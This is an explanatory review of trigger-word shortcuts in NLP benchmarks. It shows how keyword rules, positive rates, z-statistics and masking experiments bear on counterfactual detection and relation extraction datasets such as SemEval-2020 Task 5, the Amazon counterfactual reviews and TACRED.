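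Pitler and Nenkova (2009), in *Using Syntax to Disambiguate Explicit Discourse Connectives in Text*, studied whether a word connects two statements at all. In "My favorite colors are blue and green", "and" only joins two colours. "Once" can introduce a clause ("once it enters the lungs") or mean "formerly" ("once used to make Kent cigarette filters"). They used the Penn Discourse Treebank, where annotators had marked 18,459 uses of 100 connectives. The negatives were the other occurrences of the same words in the same texts, so they required no further labelling.

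Only 11 of the 100 connectives served as connectors more than 90% of the time. "Although" did so in 91.4% of its occurrences, and "or" in 2.8%. Pitler and Nenkova compared a classifier that used only the word with others that used its position in the sentence's grammatical structure.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| The word only | 85.86% | 0.753 |
| Grammatical structure only | 92.25% | 0.882 |
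| Both | 95.04% | 0.923 |
| Both, and how the features combine | 96.26% | 0.942 |

The grammatical structure helps because a connective usually has a clause next to it. A clause follows "after" in "After I went to the store" but not in "After May". A classifier that wasn't given the word itself did better than one given only the word, so using the rest of the sentence clearly improves scores on the test. Pitler and Nenkova used grammatical analyses made by hand, though, and expected slightly lower scores with an automatic parser.

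They also ran a second test on the same corpus, using only the words that did connect two statements. The classifier had to choose among four broad meanings: cause or condition, time, contrast, and elaboration. It reached 93.67% accuracy using the word alone and 94.15% with the grammatical structure added, while human annotators agreed with each other 94% of the time. Most connectives nearly always have the same meaning, so a lookup table that gives every "since" the same answer does about as well on average as a person.

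## Can a keyword rule still win when every negative contains a trigger?

Yes, a keyword rule can still score well if some triggers have a much higher positive rate than others. A trigger's positive rate is the share of a dataset's sentences containing it that are labeled positive. When the rates differ a lot, a program can learn which triggers to accept. Pitler and Nenkova's word-only classifier did fairly well even though every negative contained a connective, because "although" nearly always connects two statements and "or" rarely does.

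### Two triggers and 1,000 sentences

Suppose a test asks whether a sentence is counterfactual, meaning that it describes something that didn't happen or isn't so. "I wish the strap were longer" is counterfactual, and "I wish you all a happy new year" isn't. "If I had read the reviews, I would have bought another one" is counterfactual, and "If you like tea, buy this" isn't. Each of the test's 1,000 sentences contains either "wish" or "if", with these invented counts:

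| Trigger | Sentences | Positives | Negatives | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wish | 500 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| if | 500 | 25 | 475 | 5% |

All 675 negatives contain a trigger, so a rule that labels any sentence with a trigger positive will label every sentence positive. Its precision is 0.325, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.49. A rule that uses only the trigger word, labeling "wish" sentences positive and "if" sentences negative, gets 300 true positives, 200 false positives and 25 false negatives. Its F1 is 600/(600 + 200 + 25), or 0.73.

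Now suppose the builder resamples both groups so that 32.5% of the "wish" sentences and 32.5% of the "if" sentences are positive. The overall share of positives is unchanged, so answering yes to everything still gives an F1 of 0.49. But the "wish" rule now has a precision of 0.325 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.39, which is lower than the F1 from answering yes to everything.

With more triggers, the formula for F1 determines which ones a keyword rule should accept. F1 is twice the number of correct yeses, divided by the number of yeses plus the number of positives. Accepting another trigger therefore raises F1 only if that trigger's positive rate is more than half the rule's current F1.

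On the connectives that Blanco and colleagues collected, a rule that accepts only "because" has an F1 of about 0.84. "Since" has a positive rate of 49.6%, which is more than half that F1, so adding it raises the score to 0.86. The rates for "after" (15%) and "as" (11%) are well below half, so adding either would lower the score. The decision trees in that experiment reached 0.895, and answering yes to everything would give about 0.65. A two-word lookup table therefore closes most of the gap between the trivial score and the trained model's, even though every negative in the dataset contains a word that can signal a cause.

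*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of datasets of abusive posts, distinguishes "keyword-intensity", which is how many keywords a dataset contains, from "keyword-dependency", which is how closely its labels follow them. The study concludes that more keywords help a system learn the harmless uses of those words only if the dependency is low. Reporting that every negative contains a trigger describes a dataset's keyword-intensity but not its keyword-dependency.

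### Different word lists for positives and negatives

In the extreme case, a dataset builder searches for positives with one list of words and for negatives with another. If "wish" and "if only" retrieve the positives, and "unless" and "would" retrieve the negatives, each trigger could appear only in positives or only in negatives. A lookup table would then get a perfect score. A reader might still find the negatives suitably tricky, since each contains a word that often appears in counterfactual statements.

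Sporleder and Lascarides (2005) deliberately used a collection method of this kind to train a program to recognise how two neighbouring sentences or clauses are related when no connective makes the relation explicit. To avoid labelling by hand, they searched for cue phrases for each relation and labelled each example according to the phrase it contained. They then deleted the phrases before training. If they had left them in, the program could have learned nothing but the list of phrases.

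*HQP* (Maarouf, Bär and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of Twitter posts, comes close to the extreme case. Russian propaganda is rare even among posts about the war in Ukraine, so to find likely examples, the team searched *replies* for accusations, such as "russian" together with "propaganda", and collected the posts that people had replied to. To find likely negatives, they searched the posts themselves for pairs of words from a list, such as "ukraine" and "war". Every likely negative therefore contained a listed pair, while the likely positives didn't have to. If the labels had depended only on which search found a post, a post with none of the listed pairs would almost certainly have counted as propaganda.

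Maarouf and colleagues made a version with such automatic labels for comparison. For the main dataset, they paid people to read and label all 30,000 posts, which at least partly breaks the link between search and label. The overlap between the automatic labels and the human ones was only about 41%.

The extreme case is possible in a relation extraction benchmark that leaves the trigger words in, but it is not documented. Milder versions seem easy to produce by accident. A builder with too few negatives might search for more using a new word that seldom signals the relation. That word would then have a positive rate near zero, and a system could learn to reject any example containing it.

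### Competency problems

How different may the positive rates be before they count as a flaw? Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest possible answer, which is that they may not differ at all. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature of the input should carry information about the label. In most of their analysis a feature is the presence of a word. A film review containing "amazing" is usually positive, but the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader works out which it is. So a test of that competence should give the word no predictive value. For a task with two labels the condition is

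p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every i

where y is the label, xᵢ is the presence of word i, and p(y | xᵢ) is the probability of a positive label when the word is present. Gardner and colleagues call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

Real data depart from it, and they model the departure as biased selection. Imagine a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative example with the word "amazing" comes up, the person throws it away with probability r and draws again. For every positive with "amazing" that remains, there are on average 1 − r negatives, so the positive rate becomes

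1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The rate is 50% when no negatives are thrown away (r = 0) and 100% when all of them are (r = 1). A rate of 60%, as for "wish", corresponds to throwing away a third of the negatives. Gardner and colleagues think the result looks like that of many known biases, such as instructions that prime crowd workers to use particular words, though they don't think people really collect data this way.

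### The z-statistic

A word that occurs five times and is positive in four of them may just be a coincidence. To separate coincidence from bias, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the word's observed positive rate, p₀ is the rate it would have if it carried no information, and n is the number of examples containing it. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so z is the observed deviation divided by that size. Testing thousands of words will produce some large z values by chance, so the threshold has to be higher to allow for this. For a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the correction Gardner and colleagues chose requires a z of about 5.

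They set p₀ to 0.5 for two labels and to 1/3 for three. That suits a dataset with equally common labels, but only 32.5% of the sentences in the "wish" and "if" test are positive. A word spread evenly over all of them, such as "the", would have a positive rate of about 32.5% and look strongly biased if we compared it with 50%. *CKBP v2* (2023), a dataset of commonsense statements, includes a version of the test that sets p₀ to the label's share of the whole evaluation set. By that method, p₀ is 0.325 here.

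z = (0.60 − 0.325) / √(0.325 × 0.675 / 500) ≈ 13.1

With the overall rate as the reference, "wish" scores 13.1 and "if" scores −13.1. With p₀ = 0.5, "wish" would score only 4.5, which is below the threshold for a large vocabulary, so the choice of reference rate can decide whether a builder notices the problem. Even 13.1 is too low, because examples with "wish" make up half of the data and pull the overall rate towards their own.

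The formula also explains why small biases become detectable as datasets grow. Suppose a word has a positive rate of 52% in a dataset where half the labels are positive. With 100 examples, z is 0.4, which is too small to distinguish the bias from chance. With 10,000 examples z is 4, and with 40,000 it is 8. The deviation stays at 2 points, but the deviation expected by chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Collecting more data from the same biased source therefore gives a more precise estimate of the biased rate without removing the bias.

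A word can have a high z and still be a poor shortcut. A program that relied on the 52% word would be right 52% of the time on sentences containing it, however large the dataset. To find out whether a keyword rule can win, a builder has to calculate the rule's score from each trigger's positive rate and the number of sentences it covers.

### What the test found in real datasets

Gardner and colleagues mainly examined SNLI, a dataset in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier researchers had already found words that strongly predict the answer. The most extreme is "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other training examples, according to *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023). The z-statistic also identified a very large number of words with weaker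 but reliable links to a label. These include ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the "neither" label, and "there" and "near", which are associated with implication.

To test whether models had learned these links, Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 points higher for words with the highest z for that label than for words with the lowest. For a model trained on RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was 2 points. That fits the argument about dataset size, but the two models also differed in architecture. One-word inputs are also unusual, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment may not reflect how the model treats the same word in a full sentence.

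Gardner and colleagues also tested a task closer to relation extraction, deciding what a prepositional phrase belongs to. In "We ate spaghetti with forks" the phrase belongs to the verb, and in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to the noun. In a collection of English web texts, many verb-preposition pairs predicted the answer on their own. Some of these correlations are just facts of English. After "have", a phrase with "of" almost always belongs to the noun, and a footnote in the paper says that such pairs are not artifacts. This is a sizeable concession, because the paper claims in general that every such correlation is spurious.

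Other datasets have giveaway words that have nothing to do with how claims are phrased. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) reports that in some datasets, single keywords predicted whether a statement was true far better than chance. "Michigan", "vaccines" and "pfizer" were consistently associated with false statements, and "marijuana" and "wealth" with true ones. A dataset builder who equalised the rates of the listed triggers without checking other words would miss cues like these.

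### When editing removes a cue

One way to repair a dataset is to make small changes to its sentences and relabel the results. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under their assumptions, this leaves a word with no predictive value in only three cases: the data was unbiased to begin with, the edits always add the word where it was missing and remove it where it was present, or the edits change the label exactly half the time. The second case isn't practical for a whole vocabulary.

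The third condition can be checked with the "wish" sentences. Suppose an editor changes all 500 but keeps the word "wish" in each. If no edit changes the label, 60% of the edited sentences are positive, as before. If every edit changes the label, 40% are positive, so the bias has reversed. If the edits change the label of half the positives and half the negatives, 150 positives stay positive and 100 negatives become positive, for a total of 250 out of 500. Editing the "if" sentences in the same way also gives 250 out of 500, so neither word helps to predict the label any more.

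Gardner and colleagues compared this with hand-made edits to two datasets. Gardner and a larger group had published the edits in 2020. In BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, 43% of the edits involving the median word changed the label, and nearly all the words in the edited questions passed the test. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many predictive words as the originals. This is probably because an editor turning a positive review into a negative one replaces "amazing" with "awful", so each word still appears with its usual label.

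The proof assumes that the words, the choice of which words to edit and the label changes are independent of each other. Gardner and colleagues say that no human editor can achieve this, and they offer the result as a guideline. An editor of the "if" sentences, for example, would have to make about 237 ordinary conditionals counterfactual, most naturally by changing "If you need a charger" to "If I had needed a charger". Those edits would remove the predictive value of "if" but give some to "had".

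### Is a predictive word always a flaw?

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead but argue that balancing is the wrong response. Their first objection is that cues reappear in combinations of words. In their toy training set, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A program can still get every item right by memorising the four pairs, but it would then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would make "very good" positive half the time and negative half the time, leaving nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that any intermediate level of balancing would remove all the misleading cues and still preserve the meaning.

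Serrano and colleagues later found evidence for the first half of this argument. They reweighted the training examples in SNLI and two other datasets to make thousands of words less predictive of the label. The average imbalance of single words fell in all three datasets. But among 200 randomly chosen word pairs per dataset, the average imbalance rose, and on SNLI it doubled. Models trained on the reweighted versions of SNLI and one of the other datasets were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than with an unusual one.

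This is weaker evidence against adding new negatives than it may seem, because reweighting can't create sentences. If only 13 examples with "nobody" are not contradictions, extra weight just makes the same 13 count more in training. Serrano and colleagues suggest this lack of variety as one explanation for their result. Their experiment didn't test what would happen if a benchmark builder collected a thousand new examples.

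The second objection is that balancing a dataset can remove useful knowledge. Readers fill in what writers leave unsaid with what is usually true, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. Schwartz and Stanovsky call these default assumptions fallback meanings. A model trained on a dataset in which gifts please people exactly half the time would learn that a gift carries no information about whether someone is happy, and it would be worse at reading ordinary text. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather have training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer when the text doesn't give enough information. They agree that balancing removes some misleading cues and can help models generalise.

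Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, questions whether all predictive words are alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" are both associated with praise in a collection of reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" doesn't. The link between "amazing" and praise comes from the word's meaning, while the link between "pizza" and praise only reflects these reviewers' tastes and could easily fail in other reviews.

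Eisenstein also shows that the competency condition is easy to violate. In a toy grammar of such reviews, "amazing" is uninformative only if writers negate their adjectives in exactly the right proportions. For every word to be uninformative, half of the favourable reviews would have to be of the "wasn't disappointing" kind, and half of the unfavourable ones of the "wasn't amazing" kind. Real text can fail to meet that requirement even if no annotator is biased. Similarly, biased selection could lower the rate for "if" from 50% to 5% only if a collector discarded about 95% of the counterfactual "if" sentences. It is far more likely that people use "if" mostly for other purposes. Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't identify the harmful cues from statistics without knowledge of the task.

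Trigger words are clearly more like "amazing" than like "pizza". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such words as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a reader has to notice the "not" in "the differential will not grow" to tell whether it contradicts another sentence, but the "not" alone isn't enough to decide. A good model should use the word together with its context. When Joshi and colleagues removed words of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance dropped significantly.

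Much of the disagreement goes away once we ask what the dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues themselves write that someone who wants an accurate review classifier should let it exploit "amazing", and that the word is a problem only for someone who wants to measure understanding. Training data with natural positive rates teach a model useful facts about "if" and "wish". A test in which the two words have equal positive rates leaves that knowledge intact but stops the model from earning a high score with it alone. However, the score no longer estimates how well the system would do on ordinary text, so a builder who wants both measurements needs two test sets.

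The builder of a relation extraction test can equalise how often a few dozen listed triggers appear in positive and negative examples and leave other words alone. This avoids the complete balance that Schwartz and Stanovsky show to be self-defeating. In "They arrested him after he assaulted them", a reader infers the cause from general knowledge of assaults and arrests. Including equal numbers of causal and non-causal sentences with "after" preserves that inference, as long as the builder doesn't also balance "arrested" and "assaulted".

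## What does hiding the trigger words show? The case of counterfactual statements

If a system's score depends on trigger words, hiding those words should lower it. Researchers test this by masking the words, which means replacing or deleting them before training or testing a model. One detailed masking experiment looked at detecting counterfactual statements, such as "I wish it had a warranty". This task has no marked entities, but its negative examples raise the same problem as those in relation extraction.

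Amazon Science's *Amazon releases dataset to help detect counterfactual phrases* explains why a shop would want such a system. If a review reads "I would have bought this shirt if it were available in red", a search engine that only matches words may show the shirt to someone looking for a red one.

### Why the sentences come from a trigger search

Counterfactuals are rare. Son, Buffone and colleagues (2017), in *Recognizing Counterfactual Thinking in Social Media Texts*, found them in 2% of Facebook status updates and 1% of tweets, which later papers quote as 1–2% of sentences. Only 2% of the tweeted sentences containing "if" were counterfactual, so Son and colleagues searched for phrases such as "should have" and "if only" rather than "if" alone. They dropped phrases with too many false matches and labelled the 1,637 tweets they found. About 10% were counterfactual, and the false matches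 included birthday wishes and "wish you the best".

SemEval-2020 Task 5, a competition on detecting counterfactuals, did the same with news about finance, politics and health care. The organisers matched sentences against patterns of words and parts of speech, which produced more than 60,000 candidates. They kept 20,000 crowd-labelled sentences, about 11% of them counterfactual. They kept a negative only if at least 80% of its annotators agreed on the label.

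That filter removes labelling mistakes, but it also removes negatives that readers found hard to tell from counterfactuals, which are probably the hardest negatives that contain trigger words. The best system's F1 of 90.9% was therefore measured on negatives that most readers find clear.

Even so, some labels remained debatable. Ojha, Garg and colleagues, whose team came fourth, report in *IITK-RSA at SemEval-2020 Task 5* (2020) that they often couldn't agree about the training examples. One of their system's false positives begins "Even if the Prime Minister's deal had been passed on Tuesday". This implies that the deal wasn't passed, so the system's answer looks at least as good as the official label.

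The organisers also supplied a baseline, a support vector machine (SVM), which is an older kind of classifier. It used weighted word counts to learn how strongly each word indicates either label. Ojha and colleagues measured its F1 at 14.2% on their own split of the training data, and Abi Akl, Mariko and Labidurie (2020), in *Yseop at SemEval-2020 Task 5*, measured 15.6% on theirs.

The official baseline scored so low largely because it ignored stop words, the very common words that text classifiers often discard. Ojha and colleagues point out that this removed trigger phrases like "would have" and "should have". Their own SVM, which kept the stop words and used short sequences of words, reached 60.0%, or 65.1% with parts of speech added. On sentences containing "wish" it reached 90.3%.

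Crude pattern rules do badly on this data. Abi Akl and colleagues wrote a small grammar covering four constructions, including "wish" followed by a past tense and inversions such as "had you provided". It matched 2,833 of the 13,000 training sentences, but only 593 of those were counterfactual. They also trained classifiers using only the presence or absence of 31 such features, and the best F1 for counterfactuals was 0.18. However, most of the patterns described parts of speech, so they were too coarse to distinguish "would be" from "will be".

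### How adding sentences without triggers made the trigger informative

In *I Wish I Would Have Loved This One, But I Didn't*, O'Neill, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of Amazon reviews in English, German and Japanese. They used it to test how far models rely on triggers, which they call clue phrases. For English, they listed 29 triggers, searched the reviews for them, and had professional linguists label the matches. This produced 5,023 sentences, 954 of them counterfactual. Every sentence contains a trigger, so the mere presence of one doesn't help predict the label.

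O'Neill and colleagues worried that such a set would miss counterfactuals phrased in other ways. So they made an extended version by adding 4,977 sentences that contain none of the 29 triggers. To find them, they used a language model to convert the original sentences into vectors, grouped these into 100 clusters, and took the trigger-free sentences closest to the centre of each cluster. Only 76 of the additions turned out to be counterfactual. In the extended set, 92.6% of the positives contain a trigger, compared with 45.3% of the negatives:

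| Sentences in the extended set | Counterfactual | Not counterfactual | Share counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a trigger (the original set) | 954 | 4,069 | 19.0% |
| Without a trigger (the additions) | 76 | 4,901 | 1.5% |

A sentence with a trigger is now about 12 times as likely to be counterfactual as one without. A program that rejects every sentence without a trigger discards half the data and loses only 76 positives. O'Neill and colleagues had warned that such additions might make the triggers more predictive.

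The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the main score in their masking experiment, can express the change in one number. It uses all four kinds of outcome, including the correct noes (TN) that F1 leaves out:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect classifier scores 1, guessing scores about 0, and a classifier that is always wrong scores −1. Consider the rule "accept any sentence with a trigger". On the original set it accepts everything, so both the top and the bottom of the fraction are zero, and by convention this counts as an MCC of 0. On the extended set its MCC is

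(954 × 4,901 − 4,069 × 76) / √(5,023 × 1,030 × 8,970 × 4,977) ≈ 0.29

So the sentences that were meant to reduce the bias raised this rule's score from 0 to 0.29.

If 1.5% of ordinary trigger-free sentences are counterfactual, the original set could leave out a large share of real counterfactuals, because most sentences in reviews have no trigger. But the 1.5% comes from sentences picked for their similarity to the original ones, so the true rate could well be lower.

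Even on the original set, a rule based on *which* trigger is present does well, because the triggers' positive rates differ widely. "Wish" occurs in 305 positives and 81 negatives, "would have" in 281 and 114, "should have" in 106 and 19, and "could have" in 100 and 36, while "doesn't" occurs in 11 positives and 569 negatives. A program that labels a sentence positive only if it contains any of the first four phrases would have an MCC of 0.74 if no sentence contained two of them. Some sentences contain more than one trigger, but the MCC is still 0.59 on the least favourable assumption about the overlap. O'Neill and colleagues didn't report a keyword-only baseline, and this one does about as well as some of their trained models.

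### The masking experiment

O'Neill and colleagues trained each classifier twice, once with the triggers visible and once with them masked. Three of the classifiers, mBERT, XLM-RoBERTa and XLM, were transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. All three were multilingual and small by today's standards. The other classifiers were older methods that took either word counts or averaged word vectors as input. The table shows selected results, with the MCC before and after masking.

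| Classifier | English, original | English, extended | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.73 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.48 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.76 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.59 | 0.38 → 0.42 |
| XLM | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.79 → 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.47 |
| SVM, word counts | 0.74 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.47 | 0.58 → 0.58 |
| Decision tree, word counts | 0.64 → 0.36 | 0.58 → 0.28 | 0.70 → 0.37 | 0.48 → 0.43 |

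With the trigger words hidden, the SVM lost about a third of its score in English, while mBERT's score on the original English set rose slightly. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that transformers are robust to the bias from collecting sentences by trigger, because they can learn from the rest of the sentence and don't rely on the triggers.

With the triggers hidden, the transformers did far better than the SVM in English and German, so they seem to have picked up something that word counts don't capture. The claim that they don't rely on triggers is much less certain.

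mBERT's improvement on the original English set is an exception. Masking the trigger words cost all three transformers 5 to 8 points on the extended set and 11 to 21 points in German. The improvement is also doubtful, because the paper's figures for the same comparison show mBERT's recall on counterfactuals falling from 0.93 to 0.87 and its precision from 0.71 to 0.68. Those figures imply that its MCC fell from about 0.76 to about 0.71.

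The differences between languages are more informative. Some German triggers occur almost only in positives. "Hätte" ("would have" or "had") occurs in 1,804 positives and 11 negatives, and "wäre" ("would be" or "were") in 1,397 positives and 22 negatives. Masking also hurt the transformers most in German. Most of the common Japanese triggers are weak evidence, and masking them changed little for any of the classifiers in the table. This is what one would expect if the transformers used the triggers wherever the triggers were useful. But the Japanese result may also have another explanation. Many of the Japanese triggers are verb or adjective endings, which the software may have split up or dropped before they reached the model, so the masked and unmasked versions may have differed less than intended.

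The masked task was also easier for the transformers. O'Neill and colleagues deleted the triggers for the older methods, but for the transformers they replaced each one with a padding symbol, so a transformer may still have been able to tell where a trigger had been and how long it was. In the extended set, the padding would show whether a sentence had contained a trigger, and that information alone gives an MCC of 0.29.

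### Why retraining can't show what the original model used

Even if mBERT did just as well with the triggers masked, it wouldn't follow that the model trained on the original text didn't use them, because O'Neill and colleagues trained a new model on the masked text. The new model's score shows that the other words contain enough information to do well, but not which information the original model used when it had both.

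The remaining words can also be surface cues. With "wish" removed, "I wish it had a warranty" still looks like a wish because the present-tense opening is followed by "it had". English marks counterfactuals in several places, through "if", shifts of tense and words like "were". A model that has learned these patterns may have learned part of what makes a sentence counterfactual, or it may just have a longer list of keywords. Masking only the listed triggers can't show which of these the model has learned.

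O'Neill and colleagues also argue that a model that had merely memorised the triggers should do worse without masking, because it would be overfitted to phrases that don't occur in the test data. But the training and test sentences came from the same search with the same 29 phrases, so memorising that "wish" is usually positive and "doesn't" usually negative would help on this test.

One could instead keep the model trained on ordinary text and mask the triggers only when testing it. This would measure how much the model depends on them, but imperfectly, because it would never have seen sentences with masked words and might fail for that reason alone. A simpler check, without masking, is to count how many of the 81 negatives with "wish" the model accepts, and how many of the 569 with "doesn't". A model that relies on the trigger will make most of its false positives on the "wish" sentences.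 The paper doesn't break down the errors this way.

It does list some individual errors, including both false positives and false negatives. All three transformers wrongly accepted "I must have read reviews on about 20 different models" as counterfactual. It resembles "I should have read the reviews" but describes something the writer believes did happen. All three also rejected "You would have to be 5'10 and super thin to fit into these", which the linguists had labelled counterfactual. "Would have" is one of the strongest triggers on the list, so the models weren't simply looking up phrases.

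### From product reviews to news

A model that has learned what a counterfactual is should recognise one in news as well as in reviews. O'Neill and colleagues trained mBERT on the original English reviews and tested it on the SemEval news sentences. Its MCC was 0.28, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on the SemEval data. The SemEval model transferred better, with an MCC of 0.56 on the reviews.

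Amazon Science attributes the poor result to differences between reviews and news, which are surely part of the cause. News sentences are about other subjects, and many are long, with the counterfactual inside a quotation. A low score on unfamiliar text therefore doesn't prove that a model was matching triggers.

Most of the model's errors, however, were false positives. Its accuracy was 0.59, and only 11% of the SemEval sentences are counterfactual, so missing all of them would account for only 11 of its 41 points of error. At least 30 points must therefore come from false positives, which means the model accepted at least a third of the negatives. The model trained on the extended set did worse, with an MCC of 0.19 and an accuracy of 0.42. By the same reasoning, it accepted more than half of the negatives, even though 90% of its training sentences were negative.

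A model that had learned to label sentences as counterfactual because they contain counterfactual-looking phrases would be expected to make these errors. The SemEval negatives are full of such phrases because the organisers found them by matching patterns. The model trained on the extended set, whose additions had made the presence of a trigger more predictive, accepted more of these negatives. The unfamiliar text could also have made both models more likely to accept sentences for some unrelated reason. Separating these explanations would require testing the models on news sentences that match none of the patterns. If the models rejected those sentences but accepted the negatives that match a pattern, unfamiliar subject matter would be a poor explanation.

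### A later study that reached the opposite conclusion

Nguyen and Nguyen (2024), in *Topic-Aware Causal Intervention for Counterfactual Detection*, start from the premise that models such as mBERT rely on triggers and fail when the trigger points to the wrong label. They illustrate this with four of mBERT's errors on the Amazon data, two of which are negatives that it wrongly labeled counterfactual. One is "Who would have thought a pillow could make such a difference". In the other, the writer wonders whether any man "would have put up with" a certain girlfriend. Both contain the trigger "would have".

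The other two examples, which mBERT rejected, are supposed to be counterfactuals without a trigger, but they are much less convincing. One begins "It doesn't work as well as I was hoping", but "doesn't" is on O'Neill and colleagues' list of triggers. The other is about a reviewer who doesn't like to go into the plot. In O'Neill and colleagues' version, the sentence continues "unless the blurb doesn't represent the book fairly". Nguyen and Nguyen's version drops "unless" and "doesn't", and the remaining sentence isn't obviously counterfactual. They also appear to have used the original English set, where every sentence contains a trigger from O'Neill and colleagues' list, so it has no counterfactuals without a trigger. They don't report how often mBERT failed on each kind of sentence, so their examples show that a trigger can accompany a wrong answer, but not how common this is.

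Their remedy has two main parts. The first is a topic model, a small network that uses the words in a review sentence, ignoring their order, to describe it as a mixture of 15 topics such as headphones or books. The system attaches this description to its representation of the sentence, which is meant to make the representation depend more on the overall subject and less on the triggers. An extra term in the training objective discourages the topic model from assigning the same few topics to every sentence. To address the shortage of positives, the second part computes an average representation for each label and gives the two labels equal weight when classifying, however common each was in training.

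The table shows the MCC of systems built on mBERT, multiplied by 100.

| Method | English reviews | German reviews | Japanese reviews | SemEval news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT alone | 72.3 | 77.0 | 60.9 | 68.9 |
| With triggers masked | 78.6 | 79.8 | 64.3 | 78.7 |
| With extra positives made by back-translation | 83.1 | 73.5 | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| Nguyen and Nguyen's method | 86.4 | 82.1 | 73.8 | 83.3 |

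(MCC is the safer measure here. The paper gives the new method an F1 of 83.05 on the English reviews, but with its reported accuracy of 95.52% on that test, F1 would have to be at least 87.)

Masking helped mBERT on all four datasets, but in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment it lowered the German score by 11 points. The two teams may have masked differently. Nguyen and Nguyen describe masking as a way to remove the triggers' influence on training, so they may have left the test sentences intact. If so, their result would be evidence that mBERT relies too heavily on triggers, since a model that never saw them in training did better on unmasked sentences than one that did. But back-translation, which only adds reworded positives by translating sentences into another language and back, helped more than masking on the English reviews and slightly more on the news. Part of the gain from masking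 could therefore have little to do with triggers, for example if plain mBERT was poorly tuned for so few positives.

The same doubt applies to the new method. Without the topic model, it still scored 80.6 on the English reviews, so more than half of its 14-point gain doesn't depend on the part meant to counter the triggers. It also isn't obvious why the topic should help, since knowing that a review is about headphones doesn't tell a reader whether the writer's wish came true. Topics could provide a new shortcut, because 11.9% of the clothing sentences in the extended English set are counterfactual, compared with 8.5% of the electronics sentences.

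In their most direct test of trigger reliance, Nguyen and Nguyen trained models on one language and tested them on another, where the familiar phrases don't occur. When the models were trained on Japanese and tested on English, their method raised mBERT's MCC from 49.8 to 59.4, but XLM-RoBERTa's only from 61.6 to 62.8. Multilingual models often represent a word and its translation similarly, so changing the language may not hide the triggers very well.

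Ushio and Bollegala (2022), in *Zero-shot Cross-Lingual Counterfactual Detection via Automatic Extraction and Prediction of Clue Phrases*, had already tried the reverse, which was to make models give more weight to trigger words. They trained models on English reviews translated into German or Japanese and added a second task of marking the triggers in each sentence. F1 improved in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.6 points, although most of the gains were within the margin of error. Trigger words are evidence of a counterfactual, and a model moving to a new language needs to learn which words they are. Higher scores from either approach don't show whether the model checks the rest of the sentence once it has found a trigger.

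## Why do models accept a relation that the sentence states about someone else?

Counterfactual detection classifies whole sentences, so researchers had to alter a sentence to see what a model relied on. Relation extraction allows a more direct check because researchers can keep the sentence and ask about different entities. Given "Ed was born in 1561, the son of John", a model should accept 1561 as Ed's date of birth and reject it as John's, even though the trigger "born" is present in both cases and John must also have been born in some year. Models with some of the best scores on TACRED often accepted the date for both men.

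### How TACRED's labels invite the error

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, built TACRED from an annual competition in which systems had to find facts about 100 given people and organisations. They collected sentences that mention one of these, and crowd workers labelled pairs of entities in them. Zhang and colleagues kept the unrelated pairs so that models trained on the data wouldn't be biased towards false positives.

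One of the sentences says that Irene Morgan Kirkaldy was born in Baltimore, lived on Long Island and ran a child-care centre with her husband, Stanley. The item asks only about Irene and Baltimore. Arzt, Hanbury and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?*, point out that the sentence also expresses where she lived, whom she worked for and whom she married, which are all relations on TACRED's list. It also contains useful negative examples, such as the pair Stanley and Baltimore. Unless another item asks about that pair, a model can wrongly take Baltimore to be Stanley's birthplace without lowering its score.

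It is a little unclear how common such gaps are, because Rosenman and colleagues give the figure 17.2% for two different things. Their introduction gives it as the share of entity pairs with suitable types that have a label, and a later section gives it as the share of sentences with more than one labelled pair. One of these is probably a slip. A more informative figure is that only 3.46% of the sentences have two different labels. If "no relation" counts as a label here, a program that ignored which entities were marked could in principle be right about all the other sentences.

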